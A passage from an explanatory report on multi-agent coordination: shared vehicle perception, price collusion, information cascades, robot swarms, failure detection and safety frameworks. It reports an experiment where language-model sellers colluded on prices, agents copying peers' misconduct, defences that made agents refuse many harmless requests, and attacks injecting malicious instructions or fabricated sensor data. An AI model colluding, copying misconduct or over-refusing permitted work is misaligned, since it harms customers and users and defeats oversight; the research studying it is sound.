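For a hidden cyclist without a transmitter, the middle column would be zero and the last column would stay the same. These chances apply only to a car that can receive the reports. If 10% of vehicles are equipped, a randomly chosen car has only about a 4% chance of benefiting. The calculation also assumes that equipped vehicles are randomly distributed and never miss anything in view. On a quiet street there may be no other vehicle to help, but a camera at a dangerous crossing could warn equipped cars even if there were few of them.

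Delay makes position reports less accurate. A vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second moves 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the message includes the vehicle's speed and the time of the observation, the receiver can correct for most of this movement. If the vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared during the delay, the corrected position is wrong by only 0.14 metres after 0.2 seconds, but by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, after one second.

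The receiving car also has to convert the sender's observations into positions relative to itself. If the sender misjudges its own heading by one degree, it misplaces an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres. A three-degree error misplaces the object by 2.6 metres, and it may appear to be in the wrong lane. The receiving car may then treat one cyclist as two, because her position in the message differs from the one its own sensors detect. These calculations are illustrative. The benefit of sharing observations on real roads also depends on how often drivers or automated cars would have avoided the collision anyway.

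### What makes another channel useful

A new way to detect vehicles helps most if it still works when the others fail. Cooperative perception can do this for a car behind a van because it provides a different viewpoint. Shared weaknesses are harder to spot in a system of people and procedures. The Washington controller's radar worked throughout, but he was relying on the helicopter crew to see the other aircraft.

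A detection method also needs to cover aircraft that aren't equipped for it. TCAS can command a crew to avoid an aircraft without TCAS, provided that the other aircraft has an altitude-reporting transponder. An ADS-B receiver detects other aircraft only if they broadcast their positions or a ground station relays them. A crew that assumes no aircraft are nearby because the display is empty may be worse off than a crew without a display.

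A car should record the areas it cannot see separately from those it has seen to be empty. If its sensors show no cyclist and a message reports one behind a van, the two don't contradict each other, because the car cannot see behind the van. They do conflict if the car has a clear view of the reported position and detects nobody there.

Agents then need a rule for which channel to follow. One cautious option is to let a message add a hazard but never remove one by itself. The car would slow down for a reported cyclist until it could check the report, but it would not speed up just because another vehicle reported a clear road. By contrast, the visual separation procedure in Washington let one crew's report remove a safeguard.

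Under the cautious rule, false reports, including any that an attacker sends, would make cars brake unnecessarily. People also learn to ignore real alarms when false ones are frequent. An estimated 81–87% of conflict alerts in air traffic control are a nuisance. In the half hour before the Washington collision, the tower's alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions.

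## When does observing each other make the outcome worse?

Pilots on crossing paths want a better view of each other because they all want to avoid a collision. But when sellers compete for the same customers, a better view of each other's prices makes it easier for them to stop competing. Even agents with a common goal can do worse by watching each other, if they copy one another's mistakes or hold on to an outdated choice. The sight range dilemma arose because learning agents failed to ignore information they didn't need, but some of these harms occur even when every agent reasons perfectly.

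### Sellers who can see each other's prices

Suppose two sellers share a market, and each earns 50 a month as long as both charge a high price. A seller that secretly charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost 100. Both are tempted to do this, and if they do, buyers pay less.

The threat of retaliation can prevent this. Suppose a seller that discovers a price cut responds with a price war, in which neither earns anything for six months before both return to the high price. The war costs the seller that cut its price 6 × 50 = 300. What it gains beforehand depends on how soon its rival notices:

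| Time until the rival notices | Gain from undercutting | Loss from the price war | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 300 | −250 |
| 6 months | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 12 months | 600 | 300 | +300 |

If two sellers can see each other's prices, undercutting doesn't pay, and both can keep prices high without discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. If discounts are secret, a seller that loses orders can't tell whether its rival has cut prices or customers are buying less. The economist George Stigler drew attention to this detection problem in 1964.

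The Danish competition authority unintentionally tested the idea thirty years later, as Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) describe in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*. Ready-mixed concrete keeps for only about two hours in a lorry, so a builder usually has fewer than five plants to choose from. The plants published list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, typically of more than a quarter. The authority thought that builders would get better deals if they knew what others were paying, so in 1994 it began to publish the prices that each of 18 plants had actually charged.

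The first figures came out on 8 April and the second on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at four plants around Aarhus rose by 20–25%. Those prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but by the end of the study they differed by 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared. Across the three regions the authority covered, average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

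Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But it was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more while using only about 41% of its capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. The differences between regions also fit collusion. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority published figures for only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

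The study's main weakness is that it has no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing, so it can't show what would have happened without publication. The authority dropped the policy in 1996 after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

Software agents can price in the same way. Anthropic had three to eight language-model agents sell goods in a simulated market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

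Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed until no profit was left. The Danish evidence is stronger because prices there converged and rose together. Anthropic also reports no version without the board, where copies of one model might have chosen similar prices even though they couldn't see each other's.

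### Copying choices without seeing the reasons

Agents with no conflict of interest can still mislead each other. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of how this happens among people who reason correctly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory. Its simplest model works as follows.

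Diners choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B. One is better, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. Every diner has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Diners see what earlier diners chose, but not their tips.

1. Ann follows her tip and chooses A.
2. Bob knows from Ann's choice that her tip favoured A. His tip also favours A, so he chooses A. (If it had favoured B, the two tips would have cancelled out. The model assumes that he would then have followed his own.)
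3. Carol's tip favours B. But she can tell that Ann and Bob both had tips for A, and two tips for A against one for B make A the better restaurant with a probability of 70%. She chooses A.
4. Carol would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so Dan learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade, in which agents do best to ignore their own evidence. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol starts afresh, but sooner or later two consecutive choices tip the balance. On average, only about 3.4 diners use their own tips before that happens. The chance that the cascade leads to the worse restaurant is

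0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

and it stays the same however many diners join the queue.

| What a diner late in the queue knows | Chance of choosing the worse restaurant |
|---|---|
| Only her own tip | 30% |
| Her own tip and all earlier choices | 15.5% |
| Her own tip and the tips of 100 others | Less than 0.01% |

Carol is right to follow the others, since she would be wrong more often on her own. But her decision harms everyone who comes later, because they can't tell from her choice what her tip was. They may see a hundred people in the same restaurant and assume that each had a separate reason to choose it, when the whole crowd may reflect only two tips. When the cascade is wrong, all hundred people choose the worse restaurant. If they had chosen independently, about 70 would have picked the better one, and the majority would have been a reliable guide.

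Cascades are also fragile. If somebody publicly announced one new tip for B after Ann and Bob had chosen, a tip for B of Carol's own would balance the evidence, and she would follow her own tip.

In practice, some people have stronger evidence than others, and someone with very strong evidence may break with the crowd. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this in their 2006 Music Lab experiment, where participants in parallel online "worlds" chose among the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In some worlds they could see how often others had downloaded each song, which made the outcomes more unequal and harder to predict, but a later analysis of the data found that the good songs tended to recover.

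Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents in one world chose independently. In 16 other worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. Half of these 16 worlds listed the most recommended songs first.

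Two halves of the same population recommended almost the same mix of songs when agents chose independently, but each world developed its own hits when agents saw popularity counts. For all 13 models, in the worlds with ranked lists, a song's popularity among the first 30 agents predicted its later success better than its popularity among independent agents did.

Models that scored higher on general benchmarks followed the crowd less. With ranked lists, outcomes were slightly more predictable for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for humans. But even the less easily influenced models did not reliably recover from a bad start. Human choices moved closer to the independent ranking over time in 15 of 16 worlds, while the models' choices moved in either direction and, with ranked lists, showed almost no change on average. The comparison with humans is loose, because the people in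 2006 listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked. The comparison between agents that did and didn't see the counts is much stronger, because everything else was the same.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that, in a simplified model, agents that attend to only a few others reach a consensus worth no more than a limited number of independent opinions, however large the population grows. Attending to more agents removes this limit, but only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections.

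### Robots that adapt better with fewer links

A group that has made the right choice may need to change it later. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) tested how well a swarm of 50 small robots could do this on a table one metre square. The robots had to agree on the best of several sites. They had already agreed on a site of quality 0.6 when a site of quality 0.8 appeared.

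Each robot wandered and remembered one favourite site. It broadcast the site's location, more often if it estimated the site's quality to be high, but never sent the estimate. Every two seconds it picked one of its received messages at random. If the message named a different site, the robot gave up its favourite, adopted one that other robots were broadcasting, and went to inspect it.

The swarm switched to the better site in every trial when messages reached only 10 centimetres, but often stayed with the old site when messages reached the whole swarm. In simpler simulations where every robot could receive messages from every other, swarms of more than ten robots never switched.

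The reason is that every message competes with all the others for a robot's attention. Suppose one robot has found the new site, 48 still favour the old one, and the last is undecided. If the undecided robot hears everybody, the chance that the message it picks is for the new site is

0.8 / (0.8 + 48 × 0.6) ≈ 2.7%

If it hears only the discoverer and one other robot, the chance is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. With short-range messages, a few robots near the new site can therefore persuade their neighbours and build support. With long-range messages, robots everywhere hear mostly from those favouring the old site, and the discoverers soon change back. In The Next Web's *What robot swarms can teach us about making collective decisions* (2021), Andreagiovanni Reina, one of the researchers, compares this to suggesting a new restaurant in a group chat, where the usual place tends to win. He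 recommends persuading friends one at a time.

The range can also be too short. Robots that rarely met other robots took a long time to switch, and switching was fastest at an intermediate range. Long-range messages were better when the robots only had to spread information and didn't have to vote on it.

Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, found that more links helped. They simulated 100 robots that estimated what share of a floor's tiles were black, using sensors that often misread the colour. Robots that could all hear each other reached accurate estimates much faster than robots with few links. Two differences could each explain why more links helped here but hurt in Talamali and colleagues' study. First, the floor never changed, so the robots had no outdated opinion to overcome. Second, each robot sent its estimate with a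 measure of confidence and averaged everything it heard, whereas Talamali and colleagues' robots sent only their choice, like the diners, and read one message at a time.

Watching neighbours can also leave agents with less attention for their surroundings. In the flocks simulated in *Flocking in complex environments* (2019), individuals that could attend to only a few things at once coordinated their movements well because they mostly watched each other, but they overlooked signs of danger. Below a certain attention capacity, a flock was worse at picking up new information about its environment than the same number of individuals who ignored each other.

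### When agents copy misconduct

Behaviour can spread the way opinions do. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in a 2026 security incident, AI agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to join in. How much those actions influenced them is unclear, because the agents that came across their peers' activity were probably already inclined to misbehave.

Making agents more suspicious of each other's messages is an obvious defence, but it can also stop them from cooperating. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction that would cause an explosion if the agents passed it on and carried it out. As a defence, they gave agents either a written instruction to beware of suspicious messages or a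 "vaccine", which was a false memory of having safely refused a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also warned the others.

In a separate test, agents with the same defences received unusual but harmless requests. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
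|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented almost half of the explosions, but they also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The share of harmless requests that one version of GPT-4o accepted fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. The active vaccine prevented at least as many explosions with no measurable loss of cooperation, so the extra refusals were avoidable, at least in this laboratory. An example may have helped the agents tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than a general warning did.

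The attacks were simple, newer models may respond differently, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well a team works together. But the study shows why developers should test a defence on ordinary work as well as on attacks, since the instructions and the active vaccine look about equally good when judged only by the explosions.

### Conditions for useful observation

Agents with a common goal can do worse if they see each other's opinions before forming their own. Suppose the first 15 diners choose without seeing each other, and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. The chance that the later diners settle on the worse restaurant then falls from 15.5% to about 3%. The first 15 are worse off, because each has only a tip that is wrong 30% of the time. If the diners could show each other their tips and not only their choices, nobody would have to choose alone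 for the later diners' benefit.

The same reasoning applies to agents that check each other's work. A reviewer who has seen the previous reviewer's verdict may add little to it. Copies of the same language model may add little even if they work separately, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

When interests conflict, better coordination doesn't necessarily produce a better outcome. The concrete plants in Aarhus coordinated very successfully on high prices, at their customers' expense. Like the employees in Brandts and Cooper's experiment who saw everyone's effort, the plants could tell whether the others were keeping to the high level, and they all earned more as a result.

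The outcome therefore depends on who can see which prices. A builder who asks three plants for quotes sees all three prices, while each plant sees only its own, so the builder can compare them without helping the plants detect a price cut. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) point out in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* that economists disagree about how transparent markets should be, partly because sharing information can also help firms plan, which benefits their customers. One compromise would be to publish only a regional average. Builders could then recognise a high quote, but a plant couldn't see which of its rivals had offered a discount. This would fail in a region with only two plants, because each could work out the other's price from the average and its own.

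## How is losing sight of other agents analysed as a safety threat?

When robots, vehicles or computer systems lose sight of each other, it is usually by accident, and they can collide or make contradictory decisions. To judge how dangerous a loss is, a safety analyst needs to know what caused it, which agents it affects, whether anybody has noticed and what harm could follow.

### What causes the loss

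Faulty equipment and the surroundings cause many losses of contact between agents. *A Model for Multi-Agent Autonomy That Uses Opinion Dynamics* (2023) reports both causes in a two-hour field mission with eight vehicles at MIT's sailing pavilion. About 70 minutes in, one vehicle, Deb, unexpectedly stopped communicating. All the vehicles also intermittently lost contact with some of the others as the number of neighbours within radio range changed.

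An attacker who jams the radio can cause the same loss, but the risk is harder to estimate. Faults tend to occur at random moments, and engineers can measure how often they happen. An attacker can wait until the loss would do the most harm and block several channels at once, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk from an attack.

Other losses of visibility follow from design choices. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, explains that when two companies' AI agents deal with each other, neither company can inspect the other's agents, and each keeps its own logs. Some of this separation is deliberate, because agents that share enough information to coordinate well may also reveal private information.

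Security measures can remove information too. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a filter that drops some of the context from a query while cleaning it up, so the database returns the wrong data. Designers can plan for information loss that they introduce, but the agents may not know that anything is missing.

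### Who cannot see whom

Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, are approaching the same junction, and either could prevent a collision by stopping.

| Condition | What each robot detects | Who can prevent a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A is blind | B detects A, but A doesn't detect B | B |
| A is invisible | A detects B, but B doesn't detect A | A |
| A is isolated | Neither detects the other | Neither |
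| A sees a false robot | A detects a robot that doesn't exist | There is no collision to prevent, but A stops for nothing |

If robot A can't see robot B, then B is invisible to A, so between two robots blindness and invisibility are the same failure. In a larger fleet, they differ in who has to avoid whom. A robot with a broken sensor overlooks all the others, so they have to keep out of its way. The others may overlook a robot whose transmitter is broken, and it then has to avoid all of them without their help.

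Even in the first row, B can prevent the collision only if it realises that A won't stop. If B has right of way and expects A to yield, B may drive on even though it sees A.

Seeing an agent that isn't there can harm a team more than complete isolation. In the earlier example with two drones, the sites were worth 10 and 9, and the isolated drones both flew to the better one and collected 10. Suppose instead that the drones can see each other, but both also see a third drone at the better site that isn't there. Both believe that site is covered, so one of them takes the site worth 9. The other believes it can add nothing and may stay home, in which case the team collects only 9.

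### What silence means

When the vehicle Deb stopped communicating, a safety program called a dead-man switch halted it. People drove Deb back by remote control or by hand, restarted it and returned it to the group about 25 minutes later. The other seven vehicles continued without new commands. The loss of communication caused no reported harm, partly because Deb stopped moving.

An undetected loss is harder to deal with. If a robot hears nothing from the aisle ahead, the aisle may be empty, or it may contain a robot that has broken down or a working robot whose messages aren't getting through. It is safe to drive on only if the aisle is empty.

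How much the silence reveals depends on how reliable the link is. Suppose there is a robot in the aisle 10% of the time, and its signal fails to arrive 1% of the time. After hearing nothing, the probability that somebody is there is

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.11%

If someone is jamming the radio, no signal arrives whether or not the aisle is empty, so the probability stays at 10%. A robot that doesn't know about the jamming underestimates the danger by a factor of about 90.

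When robots send a regular signal, known as a heartbeat, silence is more informative. If robot B should hear from robot A every second and doesn't, B can rule out the possibility that A was never there, but it still can't tell whether A or the communication link has failed.

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages between computers can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the working computers will ever reach a joint decision. They can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one, so they can't know whether to keep waiting for it.

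Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed in 1996 that a little extra information is enough. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, each computer has a failure detector, which keeps a list of the computers it suspects of having crashed. The detector may make mistakes and correct them later. Chandra and Toueg describe its quality with two properties:

- Completeness means that crashed computers eventually end up on the list for good.
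- Accuracy means that the detector doesn't suspect working computers, or at least that its mistakes are limited.

A detector can easily be complete by suspecting every computer, or accurate by suspecting none, but it is harder to be both. Chandra and Toueg proved that computers can reach a decision if every working computer eventually suspects all the crashed ones permanently, and there is eventually at least one working computer that none of them suspects. More than half of the computers must also keep working. The proof assumes that messages between working computers eventually arrive, so it guarantees nothing if a link stays cut.

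A detector usually waits a fixed time without a heartbeat before it suspects that an agent has failed. Suppose robots send one heartbeat per second, and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost. A robot that suspects its neighbour after one missing heartbeat raises about 36 false alarms an hour. If it waits for three in a row, it raises one about every 12 days, but a neighbour that lost its controls while moving at 2 metres per second has travelled about 6 metres by then. A link that drops out for ten seconds causes a false alarm under either rule.

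A timeout also reveals little about its cause. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced network problems into teams of language-model agents and recorded what the agents could observe. Timeouts resulted from lost data, irregular delays, reset connections and temporary breaks in the network, among other causes. The same fixed delay also had different outcomes, leading to a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%.

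### Two halves that both take charge

A network partition splits a group into parts that can't communicate with each other, although agents within each part still can. Suppose six warehouse robots share a tunnel wide enough for only one, and robot 1 decides which robot may enter. Then the radio link between the two halves of the building fails, cutting off robots 1 to 3 from robots 4 to 6.

1. Robots 4 to 6 stop receiving heartbeats from robot 1 and conclude that it has failed.
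2. They put robot 4 in charge.
3. Robot 1 lets robot 2 enter the tunnel from the west.
4. Robot 4 lets robot 5 enter from the east, and the two robots meet in the middle.

Every robot followed its instructions, and each leader's records show only one robot in the tunnel. Engineers call having two leaders at once "split brain". If robot 1 had really failed, appointing a new leader would have been right, because waiting would have left three robots idle. Robots 4 to 6 receive the same evidence whether robot 1 has failed or is only out of contact, so no rule based on silence alone can be right every time.

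A brief loss of contact between computer systems can cause a much longer disruption. In October 2018, GitHub, a service that stores software projects, lost the connection between its main data centre on the US East Coast and a nearby network hub for 43 seconds. Automatic software put databases on the West Coast in charge. By the time the connection returned, the databases on each coast contained changes that those on the other lacked. According to GitHub's analysis, the service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because staff chose to preserve users' data over restoring the service quickly.

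### Where safety frameworks place the problem

Frameworks for multi-agent safety list the ways that groups of AI agents can fail, partly so that developers know what to test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals into miscoordination among agents with the same goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion, which is unwanted cooperation. It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

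Losing sight of other agents could fall under miscoordination, which they say is worse when agents see only part of their environment. It could also fall under the risk factor they call information asymmetries, which includes limits on how much and how quickly agents can communicate.

But miscoordination also includes failures between agents that see everything they need. In one of the report's experiments, a language model trained on US driving rules moved right for emergency vehicles, while another trained on Indian rules moved left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models received descriptions of the scene, so they needed a common convention rather than better sensors.

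Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, except where agents have to decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources. This is plausible for misunderstandings. When a message never arrives, a more capable agent may be better at noticing that it is missing, but still can't read it.

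The Gradient Institute has published two frameworks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that all belong to one organisation. They list six failure modes:

- errors that spread from agent to agent;
- communication failures;
- shared weaknesses among agents built on similar models;
- conformity;
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do;
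- individually sensible goals that lead to a poor joint result.

Communication failures include lost information, but also misunderstandings and conversations that go round in circles.

The 2026 report extends the analysis to agents from different organisations. Several of its categories concern visibility, but mostly what people can see. For example, no single company can observe a pattern that emerges across a whole population of agents. Someone may also shut down a supervising agent without realising that the agents it started are still running. The report does cover false agents, in which one party poses as many independent ones.

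Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt add threats to a guide from OWASP, which publishes security advice for software developers. Their category closest to losing sight of other agents is the filter that removes context. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of language-model teams and identify seven kinds of risk. The closest is an availability failure, in which an attack on shared resources degrades service to other agents. They exclude ordinary delays, and found direct evidence for this kind of attack in only one study, where blocking behaviour spread from agent to agent.

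| Framework | Closest category | What sets it apart from agents losing sight of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Miscoordination, information asymmetries | Also covers clashing conventions and deliberate secrecy |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Communication failures, wrong assumptions about others | Groups missing information with misunderstandings |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Limited visibility across organisations | Mostly about what organisations can observe |
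| Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | Context removed by security filters | Covers one cause of missing information |
| Yang and colleagues | Availability failure | Covers attacks but not accidents |

None of the five frameworks lists agents losing sight of each other as a separate threat. Arguably it belongs under other categories, because it can lead to a collision, duplicated work or no harm at all, and a framework with an entry for every cause would be very long.

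The drawback is that a developer working through such a list might test whether agents misunderstand messages without testing what happens when messages are withheld. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt recommend tests with delayed or corrupted messages and missing information, but as general checks of robustness. A separate entry would be most useful for undetected losses, since tests for these must check whether the agents notice the gap as well as whether they finish the task.

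### Taking messages away

Zhou and colleagues tested teams of language-model agents on 100 tasks, ranging from finding information on shopping sites to fixing software. In a typical team, one agent planned the work, another gathered evidence, a third checked it and a fourth made the final decision. The researchers blocked, delayed, shortened or altered messages at chosen points, then counted how many of the resulting failures were silent, meaning that the team carried on as if nothing had happened and failed only later.

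| What happened to the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
| Some of the content was wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived in its place | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrived or missed its deadline | 0% |

A missing message was easy to notice because the next agent was waiting for it, but a message with a gap in it looked normal. The danger of silence therefore depends on whether an agent expects a message, and a robot at a junction may have no reason to expect one.

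The figure for partial messages depends on what counts as a failure. Many tasks required supporting evidence with the answer, and a run could count as a failure without it. In one example, the team gave the right answer, but three required pieces of evidence had been lost on the way. A user who cares only about the answer would count fewer failures.

Noticing a loss was rarely enough to save the task. In two of the three team designs, the evidence could reach the final decision by only one route. When evidence was lost, these teams failed about 97% of the tasks they had completed without interference. In the third design, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent that made the decision, and the failure rate was 37–62%, depending on the model. This second route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the evidence was lost on the first route,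 but by less than one point when it was lost before the routes split.

In 110 runs on website administration tasks, the result of an agent's search failed to arrive. In 82 of these runs, another table of results reached the team later, giving it a second chance to observe what it had missed, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed.

The team designs that did badly include one that Zhou and colleagues call hierarchical. This seems to contradict *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, where hierarchical teams coped best with faulty members, with performance falling by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But the faulty agents in that study made mistakes rather than falling silent, and each hierarchy had two agents that could discuss the work under a third. Another agent can correct a mistake it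 sees, but that doesn't help when a message is lost and the evidence in it has no other way to reach the decision. A structure's name is therefore a poor guide to how well it copes with lost messages.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 kinds of faults in three existing multi-agent systems. The communication faults, which could be tested in only one of the systems, sent messages too often, to the wrong agents or back to the sender. That system still completed over 93% of the tasks it could normally do. This suggests that surplus messages do little harm, but it doesn't show how a system copes when messages are missing.

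Removing important information more closely resembles losing sight of other agents. When this information was removed, Camel, in which two agents pass information back and forth, completed about 67% of its usual tasks. MetaGPT, in which all agents can read a shared pool of messages, completed more than 90%. Jia and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the shared pool, but Camel was shopping online and MetaGPT was writing code, so the tasks may explain part of it.

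Agents may also manage without messages if they can observe each other directly. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) compares two teams of simulated football players, ISIS'97 and ISIS'98, with and without communication. Losing communication delayed agreement among the ISIS'97 players three to four times as much as among the ISIS'98 players, who were better at monitoring the field. The study concludes that ISIS'98 could give up communication fairly safely, but that ISIS'97 would score significantly worse without it. The teams also differed in other ways, so the comparison supports but does not prove the explanation that better monitoring made ISIS'98 less dependent on communication.

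For agents that learn by trial and error, the effect of lost messages also depends on their training. Agents that receive every message during training have no reason to learn how to act without them. Woojun Kim, Myungsik Cho and Youngchul Sung reported in 2019 that randomly dropping messages during training made agents more robust to later communication errors.

### False and erased observations

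Jieyu Lin, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in 2020 that false observations given to one agent can make a team that has learned to work together lose. They altered what the agent observed in a StarCraft II battle so that it would make harmful choices. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, although its other members still observed the battle correctly.

This result is a worst case, because the researchers chose the false observations to do as much harm as possible, and a broken sensor would rarely produce them by chance. The result also comes from a single team in a game, but it shows that a team can depend heavily on every member, even if most members see normally.

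Cooperative driving has a similar weakness, since vehicles that share what their sensors detect can also share false information. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024), Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues tested whether one dishonest vehicle could make another detect an object that wasn't there or overlook one that was. More than 86% of attempts succeeded in detailed simulations, and the researchers also carried out attacks with real vehicles. An erased object is more dangerous than a false one because the car may hit something it would otherwise have avoided.

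If a car merges its own data with the data it receives before deciding what is there, the received data can erase an object. The cautious rule described earlier, under which a message can add a hazard but never remove one, would protect objects that the car detects itself, but not a cyclist behind a van whom the car knows about only from other vehicles.

James Tu and colleagues found in 2021 that a manipulated message could severely reduce how well a simulated vehicle detected objects, but that the effect weakened as the number of honest vehicles increased. Such an attack is therefore harder to defend against on a quiet road with only two equipped vehicles.

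A dishonest vehicle is also hard to catch by watching how it drives. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (2011) describes a car that monitors another car to check whether it follows the traffic rules. If the other car behaves strangely, it may be reacting to a third car that the observer can't see, or it may be pretending that there is one. The observer can't tell what the correct path would be without knowing whether the third car exists.

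In teams of language-model agents, the harm depends partly on whether an agent checks what other agents tell it. Jia and colleagues instructed a checking agent to trust another agent's work unconditionally, then put errors into that work. The team completed 70.6% of its usual tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 obeyed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. Newer models may respond differently.

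### Which of these harms have occurred?

The best-documented harms involve people and conventional software. Aircraft have collided after crews lost track of each other, and GitHub's databases diverged after a network partition. False agents have also appeared outside the laboratory. In March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport received collision warnings about aircraft that did not exist. Senator Ted Cruz later said that nearby tests of anti-drone equipment by the Secret Service and the Navy had interfered with the warning system. No collision resulted, but false warnings can distract crews during landing.

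For language-model agents, the evidence that lost messages cause failures comes mainly from experiments in which researchers deliberately removed messages. These experiments measure what happens after a loss, but not how often losses occur in ordinary use. Records of ordinary failures suggest that missing information is a minor cause. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a study of 1,600 records from seven systems. Withholding information accounted for 0.85% of the failures, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and losing conversation history for 2.8%, compared with 15.7% for needlessly repeating steps.

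Those figures may understate the problem, because a message that was never sent leaves little evidence for a reviewer to find. Agents in research systems also often run on the same machine, where few messages go missing. Agents that belong to different companies and communicate over the internet have more chances to lose contact.

The attacks on cooperative driving have succeeded in simulations and staged tests, but these don't show how often anyone would attempt them on public roads. The evidence is thinnest for large populations of agents from many organisations. Reid and colleagues (2026) argue that in such populations one party could pose as many agents, and dangerous patterns could develop unseen by any participant. Both risks follow from how such systems work. Reid and colleagues also point out that organisations rarely publish the failures they discover internally. The shortage of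 reported incidents is therefore only weak evidence that these harms are rare.

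## How can a group keep working after its members lose sight of each other?

With extra sensors, agents lose sight of each other less often, and an agent that remembers where the others were can manage for a while without seeing them. When neither is enough, agents have to act without knowing what the others are doing. Designers can prepare for this in several ways, some of which work even if the agents don't notice they have lost contact.

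### Choosing at random

Suppose ten identical drones can each fly to any of ten sites, and every site is worth 1. If they can't see each other and all follow the same rule, such as taking the first site on the list, they all go to the same one and collect 1 out of 10. If each drone picks a site at random instead, a given site stays empty only when all ten drones miss it, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. The drones therefore cover 65% of the sites on average. For n drones and n sites, the average share is

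1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

which approaches about 63% as n grows.

Drones can choose sites at random without exchanging messages or agreeing on anything beforehand. But if they keep choosing at random while they can see each other, they lose about a third of the total, because they could have coordinated to cover all ten sites. Contact can also fail too suddenly for an operator to change the drones' instructions. Hill and colleagues therefore ask whether a single amount of randomness can work both with and without observation.

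The agents in their model use the marginal-contribution utility and revise their choices one at a time. An agent picks each option with a probability proportional to

e^(utility of the option / temperature)

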